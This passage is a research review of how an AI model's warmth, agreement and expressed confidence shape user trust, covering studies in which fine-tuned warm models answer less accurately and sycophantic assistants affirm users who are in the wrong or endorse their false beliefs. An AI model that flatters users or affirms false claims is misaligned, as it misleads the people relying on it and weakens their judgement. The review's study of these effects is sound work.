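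### A neutral assistant that persuaded more

The same team's flood-barrier experiment suggests a different conclusion. Yazan and colleagues made four versions of the assistant that argued against the experts' budget, all running on GPT-5.4. Two were warm and two were neutral. One of each kind explained its points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and the others left these out. All four used the same counterarguments.

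Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The neutral assistant that made no personal references lowered their confidence the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. With both, it was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral assistant without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suited a friendly assistant but jarred with a neutral one.

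Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people turned against the budget, and it did not clearly change their emotional trust in the assistant or their trust in its competence. Participants' own characteristics predicted their decisions better than warmth did. Yazan and colleagues offer two untested explanations for why people with higher self-rated AI literacy followed the assistant more while trusting its competence less. These participants may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's argument, or they may have used its advice without thinking highly of the assistant.

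Several differences between the experiments could explain why warmth seemed to raise reliance in only one of them. The six questions had right answers, and participants who searched the web often found sources that disagreed. They had to choose an answer, and tone could have influenced their choice. The flood-barrier city was invented, so participants had nothing to look up, and a poor decision harmed nobody.

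The assistants also had different tasks. A chatbot that answers a trivia question is giving people what they asked for, so its friendliness looks like part of the help. An assistant that praises someone's question before arguing against a panel of experts can seem to be using a sales tactic, and emojis may seem out of place in a discussion of flood risk. Yazan and colleagues raise both possibilities. They also note that the warm answers were easier to read, and that warmth no longer had a significant effect on persuasion once they controlled for length and readability. Since the warm tone itself changed the readability, this doesn't settle whether tone or readability mattered.

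Both experiments tested what happens when an already fairly friendly chatbot becomes friendlier. Participants rated even the neutral versions above the midpoint for warmth, at 4.78 and 4.49 on seven-point scales. Chance may also explain the two headline results, more agreement with wrong answers and less persuasion, which had p-values of 0.030 and 0.031 in experiments that tested many things at once. The most likely explanation for both results is that extra warmth has a small effect on what people do, and the direction of that effect depends on whether friendliness suits the task. An experiment with real stakes, a known right answer and several levels of warmth could test this.

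### Coldness and rudeness

Making an assistant warmer increases trust more when it starts out cold. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, nearly all the gain in trust came from raising warmth from minimal to medium. People may punish coldness more than they reward extra warmth, and research on older adults fits this pattern.

In *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 70 Americans aged 60 to 83 a series of illustrated scenes with sound. In each scene, a voice assistant called Robin gave a reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why. Half the participants heard an agreeable Robin and half a disagreeable one. The median trust rating was 3.75 out of 5 for the agreeable Robin and 3.35 for the disagreeable one. The agreeable Robin also seemed more empathetic and likeable, but not detectably more intelligent.

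The disagreeable Robin was rude, not just reserved. Participants complained of "unnecessary digs", and one participant's question became the paper's title. In an example from the team's later work, the agreeable Robin says it thought a reminder about the bins might be helpful, while the disagreeable one says to take the rubbish out now. The experiment had no neutral version, so it cannot show how much of the gap in trust arose because politeness raised trust and how much because rudeness lowered it. Given Kadambi and colleagues' result, rudeness probably explains more of the gap.

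The agreeable Robin's advantage in trust seemed to shrink in emergencies. It was statistically significant for routine reminders but not for alerts about dangers such as fire. Mathur and colleagues take this to mean that clarity may matter more than warmth when something is urgent. That is plausible, but the advantage could be the same size in both situations and still be significant in only one, especially when only 35 people heard each version.

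*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) tested the difference directly with 140 participants and added extraverted and reserved versions of Robin. Participants again trusted the agreeable version more than the disagreeable one, but this time the effect of Robin's personality did not detectably differ between reminders and emergencies. The experiments are so similar, including 35 people per version, that they may share participants. The later one is therefore better read as a more careful analysis than as an independent replication, and it weakens the claim that warmth matters less in emergencies.

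In emergencies, people trusted Robin about a quarter of a point more when it explained an alert with current sensor readings than when it referred to earlier conversations. For routine reminders, the source of the evidence made no detectable difference. Trust also did not differ clearly between the extraverted and reserved versions, so people responded to kindness rather than liveliness. In all of these comparisons, participants watched scenes about a fictional man called Arthur and had nothing to act on, so the researchers measured reliance by questionnaire.

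### Matching tone to the stakes

Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao found clearer signs that the right tone depends on the situation. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* that their 447 participants in China first spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot about stress. The chatbot was supportive and used emojis with some participants, and was formal and efficient with others. Each participant then read a moral dilemma that either carried no risk of death or was a matter of life and death. The chatbot recommended either accepting harm to one person to prevent greater harm or refusing to cause any harm.

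People tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy in the less serious dilemmas. In life-and-death dilemmas, they credited the formal chatbot with more capacity for moral judgement and concern, particularly when it accepted one harm to prevent a greater one. Dolan reports this result for moral capacities, not trust, so the evidence that people trust a formal chatbot more when lives are at stake is indirect.

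This need not conflict with the results for Robin. Zhang and Zhao compared warmth with a serious, professional manner, which suits a grave decision, whereas Mathur and colleagues compared it with rudeness. A doctor giving bad news can drop the jokes without becoming curt, and an assistant might be able to do the same. Because moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, an experiment that uses them cannot show whether people's trust was well placed.

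### A preferred adviser with worse results

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) could compare trust in an AI adviser with the quality of its advice. Each of their 64 participants played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. The adviser asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed several companies in separate conversations. Participants rated the companies, and the researchers judged the adviser by how closely the resulting ranking matched one based on a financial expert's scores.

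Participants who compared two advisers with different personalities preferred the extroverted one, were more satisfied with it and reported more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice. More generally, people seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice they got.

The result cannot be attributed to warmth alone. The researchers made the extroverted adviser high in agreeableness and openness as well as extroversion, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. They gave the other adviser the opposite profile. An adviser instructed to be careless may give worse advice for that reason, however friendly it is. The traits may also have had opposing effects, since Byeon and colleagues found that agreeableness made a chatbot's information more credible and extraversion made it less so. The experiment does show that people can prefer and trust the adviser that serves them less well,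 and that a pleasant conversation gives them little reason to notice.

### Training five models to be warmer

Warmth would still be a useful cue if warmer assistants happened to be more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something close to this by making existing models warmer and counting their errors. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

The researchers took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations donated by users. They balanced the sample between factual questions, advice, creative writing and other uses. GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts, and the researchers checked 50 rewrites against the originals. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

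The researchers tracked the change with a score based on whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training examples and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters agreed that the trained versions sounded warmer.

Both versions of each model then answered questions from four tests. Three, with 500 questions each, covered general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. The fourth had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models had higher error rates on all four, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for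 differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points.

They also added sentences to the questions to imitate how people talk about themselves in real conversations. Some sentences expressed an emotion, some described the user's relationship with the assistant, and some mentioned how much was at stake. In further tests, the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

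| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the assistant | 5.24 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap more than any other single addition. Anger, happiness and closeness to the assistant made no clear difference. This is worrying because an upset person may be more likely to want a warm assistant and less likely to check what it says.

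Some of the warm models' errors occurred without any pressure from the user. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives an example in which a user simply asks whether the Apollo missions really put people on the moon. The original model answers yes and describes the evidence as overwhelming. The warm model responds that it is important to acknowledge the many differing opinions, treating a settled fact with the tact appropriate to a question about religion.

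### Points and percentages

In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues give a larger figure, error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The average increase of 7.43 points, which is below that range, covers all five models and all four tests when the user asks a plain question. The average is higher when the message includes a false belief (11 points), sadness (11.9), or both a false belief and an emotion (12.1). The paper does not link the range of 10 to 30 to specific models or conditions. The range presumably describes the worse combinations of model, test and message, and it should not be taken as the typical effect of warmth.

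The university's press release adds to the confusion because Rocher and colleagues write there that the warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a percentage increase, not an increase in percentage points. If a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, an increase of 10 percentage points means 30 wrong answers, but an increase of 10 per cent means only 22. The average percentage increase in errors was about 60%, because some of the tests had few errors to begin with. For plain questions, the clearest summary is that the warm chatbots gave about seven more wrong answers in every hundred.

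Another widely repeated figure is that the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. This is also a relative increase, not the rate at which they affirmed false beliefs.

### Was warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for explanations other than warmth, such as a general loss of capability. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematical reasoning, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The knowledge test was multiple choice, whereas the four main tests asked for free text. The models may therefore have kept the relevant information but used it less reliably when they had to write to someone.

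Shorter replies were another possible explanation for the increase in errors, since the warm models averaged 734 characters per reply against 877, and longer replies contained slightly fewer errors. But controlling for length only reduced the average increase from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important control was a set of cold models, made by training Qwen-32b, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If training on these conversations were itself harmful, the cold models should have got worse too, and mostly they did not. The comparison is slightly less well controlled for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate, so each training step changed the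 model less.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this interpretation. It reports that much of the damage from training on ShareGPT, the collection Ibrahim and colleagues used, comes from distribution shift, not the warm rewriting. That is, the examples differ from what the model would normally write. A recent model that learns to imitate an older chatbot's replies may pick up some of that chatbot's weaknesses, whatever the tone.

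The two results seem to conflict, because cold rewriting used the same conversations and did little harm. Both could be right if cold rewriting is itself beneficial. An instruction to be direct and concise may remove vague or evasive passages, which could offset the harm done by the old conversations. If so, comparing warm models with cold ones would overstate the harm from warmth, and a fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold examples may differ in more than warmth.

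However, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* also describes models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for replies that scored well on empathy. These models became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts, and they did worse on a measure of honesty. Warmth training probably reduces accuracy somewhat, but warmth may not account for the full 7.43-point loss.

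Ibrahim and colleagues also tested three of the models by instructing them to be warm instead of training them to be. Errors tended to rise again, though the increases were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest drops in accuracy came when the user stated a false belief, with falls of up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama. Distribution shift cannot explain these drops, because there were no new training examples.

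*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) extends this to 13 smaller models that anyone can download. Each model played characters who were high or low in agreeableness, and the study measured how much more it sided with the user when the character was agreeable. The effect was strong in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, much weaker in others, such as GPT-OSS 20B, and absent or reversed in some. Whether a friendly character makes a model less truthful therefore depends on how the model was trained.

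All five models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and newer models make far fewer errors on questions like these. The experiment therefore can't show how many errors warmth adds to an assistant in use at the end of 2026. Warmth probably adds fewer errors on plain questions if the model rarely makes mistakes, but even a more knowledgeable model may not contradict a user who is upset.

### What a user can infer from a warm tone

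Even if we accept the Oxford figures, a warm tone is a very weak guide to whether any one answer is correct. Suppose a user gets half their answers from an original model that is wrong 20% of the time and half from its warm version, which is wrong 27.4% of the time. The correlation between a warm tone and a correct answer is then about −0.09. If the original model is wrong 30% of the time and the warm version's error rate is 12 points higher, the correlation is about −0.13. In the invented example of the two assistants that hedge equally often, the selective assistant's hedges had a correlation of 0.49 with error.

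Warmth is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. If it predicts anything, it predicts slightly more errors, so it isn't a good reason to trust an answer more. But users who distrusted every friendly answer would gain almost nothing and would reject many correct ones.

The comparison also applies only to two versions of the same model. Assistants from different developers or different years can differ in accuracy by much more than 7 points, so a cheerful new model may easily be more accurate than a curt old one. Tone is a slightly better clue to accuracy when a familiar assistant becomes friendlier after an update, because the developer may have changed more than the assistant's tone.

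### Combining warmth with accuracy

The rewritten replies in the Oxford experiment were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals. If they did, the models learned a style from these examples rather than falsehoods, yet their answers still became less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. In the human writing that models learn from, people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model may have learned to combine the two. And when people rate replies during training, they may reward warmth over correctness, which would strengthen the link between warmth and inaccuracy. Neither explanation has been tested, but both imply that the link comes from the training material and that different material could weaken it.

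Their proposed remedies include rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist telling a client something unwelcome. An instruction might also help, and *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* recommends adding a line such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to the prompts for friendly characters. But in the tests described in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, instructions alone did not reliably remove sycophancy.

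In those tests, training a model to adapt its tone to the task worked better for honesty and sycophancy, while training it to be warm throughout improved empathy more consistently. Neither approach was better on every task. Adapting the tone also fits what users seem to want, if Zhang and Zhao are right that people prefer a different manner when the stakes are high.

A simpler method is to write a neutral answer first and then make its tone warmer. The warm chatbot in the six-question experiment by Yazan and colleagues reworded finished neutral answers, so warmth could not affect which answer it gave. An assistant could do the same in everyday use, though it would have to write each reply twice. The rewrite would need checking, because adding reassurance to a medical answer can weaken a warning without changing any facts.

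## Agreement and disagreement

Agreement is a separate cue from warmth, and potentially a more useful one. A well-informed adviser's agreement is usually a reason to believe a claim, but it is weak evidence if the adviser would have agreed with a false claim too.

### What an assistant can agree with

Sycophancy covers endorsing false claims and affirming conduct that doesn't deserve it, but not agreeing with a user who is right, such as one who says that Paris is the capital of France. If the user says that the capital is Nice and the assistant agrees, anyone with an atlas can check the claim. An assistant can also affirm a user's conduct or self-image, for example by telling someone who kept a friend waiting out of spite that they were entitled to do it, and no reference work can settle whether that affirmation is deserved.

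*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines "social sycophancy" as excessive affirmation of users' actions, views or self-image. An assistant can do this even when it rejects what the user literally says. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's statement but also validates the user.

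An assistant can be very sycophantic in one way and much less so in another. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made mildly and strongly sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. Both versions validated users in 94% of replies to questions about personal and social situations. But when the researchers described the same dispute from each party's side, the strong version sided with both parties in 63% of cases, compared with 41% for the mild one. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the strong version ended with the right answer only 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the mild one. A user who noticed only how supportive the two versions were would have missed these differences.

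How much a user can learn from agreement depends on how often the assistant agrees with mistakes. Suppose a user is right about 60% of the claims they put to two assistants, and both assistants agree with all of those. If the first also agrees with 20% of the wrong claims, its agreement raises the chance that the user is right from 60% to 88%. If the second agrees with 90% of the wrong claims, its agreement raises the chance only to 62.5%. The user can't see this difference in the wording of the agreement. Disagreement from either assistant would show that the user was wrong, but the second rarely disagrees.

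### Taking the user's side in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

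The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the asker's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts and affirmed the user in 47% of the harmful statements. On ordinary requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, appears to be the average of the three gaps between models and people, in percentage points. Readers who take it as a relative increase would underestimate the difference on ordinary advice, where the models affirmed users more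 than twice as often as people did. However, the forum posts exaggerate the contrast because the researchers picked cases in which human support was zero by definition.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what this affirmation does to users. The researchers fixed their analysis plans in advance. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that defended or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much affirmation changed participants' answers on seven-point scales, compared with criticism.

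| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own quarrels. Even so, when participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

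Affirmation also made people think better of the assistant. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, and reported 6 to 8% more trust in its capability (performance trust) and 6 to 9% more trust in its integrity (moral trust). They were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Trust rose by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, a modest gain compared with the changes in how right people thought they were.

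A warm, human-like tone did not detectably change how much affirmation swayed people's judgement, so making a sycophantic assistant sound drier would probably not protect its users. When the researchers labelled a reply as AI, people trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much. The warning-label experiment found a similar gap between what people thought of a chatbot and how much it influenced them.

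Participants often described the affirming assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The mistake was partly understandable, because each participant heard only the advice given to their own side. To detect the assistant's bias, they would have had to present the dispute again as the other person and see whether it changed sides, which is how Naveed and Fain tested their models. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser objective.

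### Compared with a neutral assistant

Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that disapproved of the user's conduct. They considered including a neutral condition, but found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Without that condition, their results can't show whether people reward affirmation or punish criticism.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. To produce the neutral replies, they had GPT-4o write a reply and then used a second pass to remove any validating language. In an experiment with 391 people who wanted advice on a personal situation, the sycophantic assistant scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 higher on esteem, meaning recognition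 of the user's strengths. It scored no higher on information. So people do reward affirmation itself, but they seem to value it as support and not as better advice.

The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks to see whether the appeal wore off. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant. The sycophantic one made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. People also found it more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. They still preferred to consult friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral assistant.

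The effect is small (0.19 standard deviations), and inclination to ask for advice is not quite the same as trust. But the effect persisted, so the appeal of affirmation isn't limited to a first meeting. Affirmation did not clearly serve users' interests, since people with the sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

### Sharing an opinion or a personality

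People may trust an assistant because it resembles them, but experiments on similar personalities gave mixed results. *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) separated similarity of personality from similarity of opinion. In the study, 1,000 people in the UK talked with a chatbot based on GPT-5 about one of five questions, such as whether to tax the rich more or whether space exploration is worth the money. The researchers had already measured each participant's opinion and extraversion. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against, and to behave like an extravert or an introvert.

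Trust was more strongly linked to sharing the chatbot's opinion than to sharing its personality. An opinion match one standard deviation closer went with about a fifth of a standard deviation more trust (a standardised coefficient of 0.218). The coefficient for matching personalities was −0.069. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extraverts did, possibly because conversation between two reserved parties is halting. People also rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as warmer and more competent.

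The questions had no agreed answers, so nobody can say whose trust was misplaced. Someone with good grounds for a view can reasonably think better of a source that shares it. But the chatbot's opinion was assigned at random, so its agreement was no evidence of good judgement. A commercial assistant that adapts to each user's opinions would gain trust from all of them in this way, including those with opposite views.

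### Agreement that looks like flattery

Agreement can also lower trust if it seems insincere. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 Americans discussed driverless cars with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot either adopted the participant's view or kept presenting both sides. In each case, it either praised the participant ("That's an excellent point!") or stayed neutral and professional. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

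| Tone | Adopted the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed less authentic when it came with praise than when it came without. Among people whose chatbot both praised them and agreed with them, 26 commented that it was too agreeable, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. By contrast, a man whose neutral-sounding chatbot had adopted his opinion thought it agreed because he was making good points. The assistant's bias may have been harder to spot when it flattered less.

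The evidence that this affects trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Sun and Wang infer the effect because people who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, but they don't report a direct difference in trust between the four versions. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81. Still, Cheng and colleagues found something similar in their experiment, where affirmation raised moral trust less when the reply sounded warm and human, although that result only just reached statistical significance.

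In *Flattering to Deceive*, María Victoria Carro tested how a chatbot's agreement about facts affects trust. Each of 100 people answered three questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died, and could revise each answer after consulting a chatbot. Consulting it was required for the first question and optional for the other two. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 (94%) consulted and followed it every time, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the sycophantic version.

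This is limited evidence against sycophancy, because the agreement was deliberately exaggerated and Carro excluded 41% of participants, including some whose custom chatbot had failed to be sycophantic. She also showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, stated trust fell significantly only in the half that saw those answers. Learning that the chatbot had been wrong may therefore have reduced trust more than its agreeableness did.

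In the half of participants who never saw the answers, 16 people followed the sycophantic chatbot on all three questions, yet 15 of them said it was unreliable or inaccurate. The chatbot endorsed whatever they had first answered, so they could "follow" it by keeping their own guess.

Users can recognise extreme sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher on uncritical agreement than chatbots with little sycophancy. The gap was almost as large for fawning but much smaller for excitement. Without such prompting, subtler sycophancy can go unrecognised. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices solved problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot and rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. In interviews, many said they had noticed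 a difference but attributed it to how they had worded their questions.

Even people who notice sycophancy disagree about it. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, some users found the chatbot's feedback meaningless once they realised it would validate any position. Others welcomed the validation, and some compared it to the acceptance a therapist offers.

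### When disagreement earns trust

Naveed and Fain compared the two sycophantic versions with the model's default behaviour and an "objective" version, which they instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. In their discussion experiment, 200 Americans each talked with one of the four versions about a shorter working week, plastic bans and content moderation. Trust in the objective version averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale, against 4.26 for the default. People also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying.

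In separate tests with factual questions, the objective version kept the right answer under pressure 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version. People gave less trust to the version that, on facts at least, deserved more. But they had discussed matters of opinion, so they had little chance to see that the objective version was more accurate. Its instructions may also have changed its tone, so the lower trust could be partly due to how it disagreed.

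An assistant can present views other than the user's without losing trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. Trust averaged 5.49 for a chatbot that gave a balanced account, 5.17 for one that reinforced their views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. Similarly, 13 participants in Sun and Wang's experiment said they liked a chatbot that acknowledged their view and then offered others. These results suggest that people object more to a chatbot that opposes them than to one that presents other views alongside theirs.

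Disagreement earns trust most clearly when the assistant turns out to be right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports how often an assistant persuaded participants when it disagreed with them, in a study that gave them feedback on its advice over several rounds. A helpful assistant's success rate rose from 80% in the first round to 95% in the fourth. The rate fell from 77% to 54% for an assistant whose advice was mixed, and from 56% to 35% for an unhelpful one.

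After the task, people could judge roughly how often each assistant had been wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated the frequency of errors at 3.0 for the helpful assistant, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the unhelpful one. They also rated the unhelpful assistant much less reliable, at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the helpful one and 3.9 for the mixed one. Even so, in a final test the unhelpful assistant persuaded people more often than chance. Everyday users rarely get such prompt feedback, especially on personal advice, so an assistant that is right to disagree may lose users' trust immediately without their ever learning that it was right.

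Disagreement can still influence people who don't enjoy it. Participants in the experiment by Eder and colleagues rated a chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they moved further towards its position when it disagreed. This is partly because someone who already agrees has little room to move. The result still shows that ratings of persuasiveness are a poor guide to which assistant changes people's minds.

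### Do users' preferences make assistants more sycophantic?

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy. Their argument has several steps, each of which needs its own evidence: users trust assistants that affirm them, this trust shows up in ratings and return visits, developers optimise for those measures, and assistants become more sycophantic as a result.

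Users tend to trust an assistant that affirms them, but only up to a point. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions earned significantly more trust, respect or satisfaction than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the same limit in a much larger experiment. Their 1,510 participants made decisions about topics such as savings, investments and sharing money, some after chatting with an assistant in its usual style, some after chatting with a more sycophantic one, and some without a chat. They rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. This is good evidence that people didn't want more sycophancy, though the differences are too small to show that they dislike it.

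People gave affirming responses higher scores for quality in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Affirmation can also affect which assistant people choose. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, and they were more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to cite its objectivity.

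The evidence on return visits is thinner. The 13% increase that Cheng and colleagues reported was in people's stated willingness to return. Participants in the three-week experiment were paid to come back, so their attendance doesn't measure demand. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and honoured the choice for a few of them. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the more sycophantic one again, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these experiments tracked whether people returned voluntarily.

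Developers use people's ratings in training, but they also have reasons to limit flattery. Sun and Wang recount that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o it found too flattering. An assistant that users stop believing has little value to its developer, and business customers who pay for advice may care more about errors than about feeling understood.

The conclusion that assistants are becoming more sycophantic has the least support. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model offered more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no clear upward trend since 2024. Most of the messages concerned economic decisions, so the study could have missed a rise in sycophancy about personal conflicts. Even so, the incentive argument explains why assistants are sycophantic better than why they would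 become more so. If users are happiest with roughly the present level of sycophancy, optimising for their approval would keep it there.

Whether the present level of sycophancy is harmful seems to depend on the subject. The affirming chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did, and it made people less willing to repair real relationships. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply in *Science*, accepts that these experiments establish cause and effect.

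In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, the assistant in its usual style moved people 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leanings and made them somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. About 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning, so the rest could include objections the user might not have thought of. The more sycophantic version raised fewer objections and, on average, left people's leanings about where they would have been without a chat.

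## Hedging and expressed confidence

An assistant's wording also conveys a degree of certainty about its answers. If someone asks for the capital of Palau, the assistant can state the answer plainly ("The answer is Ngerulmud"), add a confidence marker ("I'm certain it's Ngerulmud"), or hedge ("Perhaps it's Ngerulmud"). It can also give its confidence as a number, such as "I'm 70% sure", or decline to answer.

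These cues could be far more useful than warmth or agreement because they concern the answer itself. Like the selective assistant's hedges in the earlier example, they can help users decide which answers to check. A fixed notice such as "AI can make mistakes" can't do this because it appears beside every answer, right or wrong.

### Confident advisers and confident witnesses

People tend to believe confident speakers. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought an adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions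 they thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone called this a confidence heuristic: people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

It is often reasonable to assume that a confident person is right, because confidence and accuracy tend to go together in people, though sometimes only weakly. But Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that listeners can drop this assumption when they get evidence against it. In the British Psychological Society's account of the study, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what the witnesses were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

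Two witnesses each made a mistake, but only one had been confident about the mistaken claim. That witness's error casts doubt on everything else they were certain about, while the other witness had been right to be unsure. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that people take confidence as a sign that a speaker is right until they see how well it matches the speaker's accuracy, and then judge the speaker by that match. Comparing the two seems to be harder than judging either alone. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used both confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only adults used the relationship between them.

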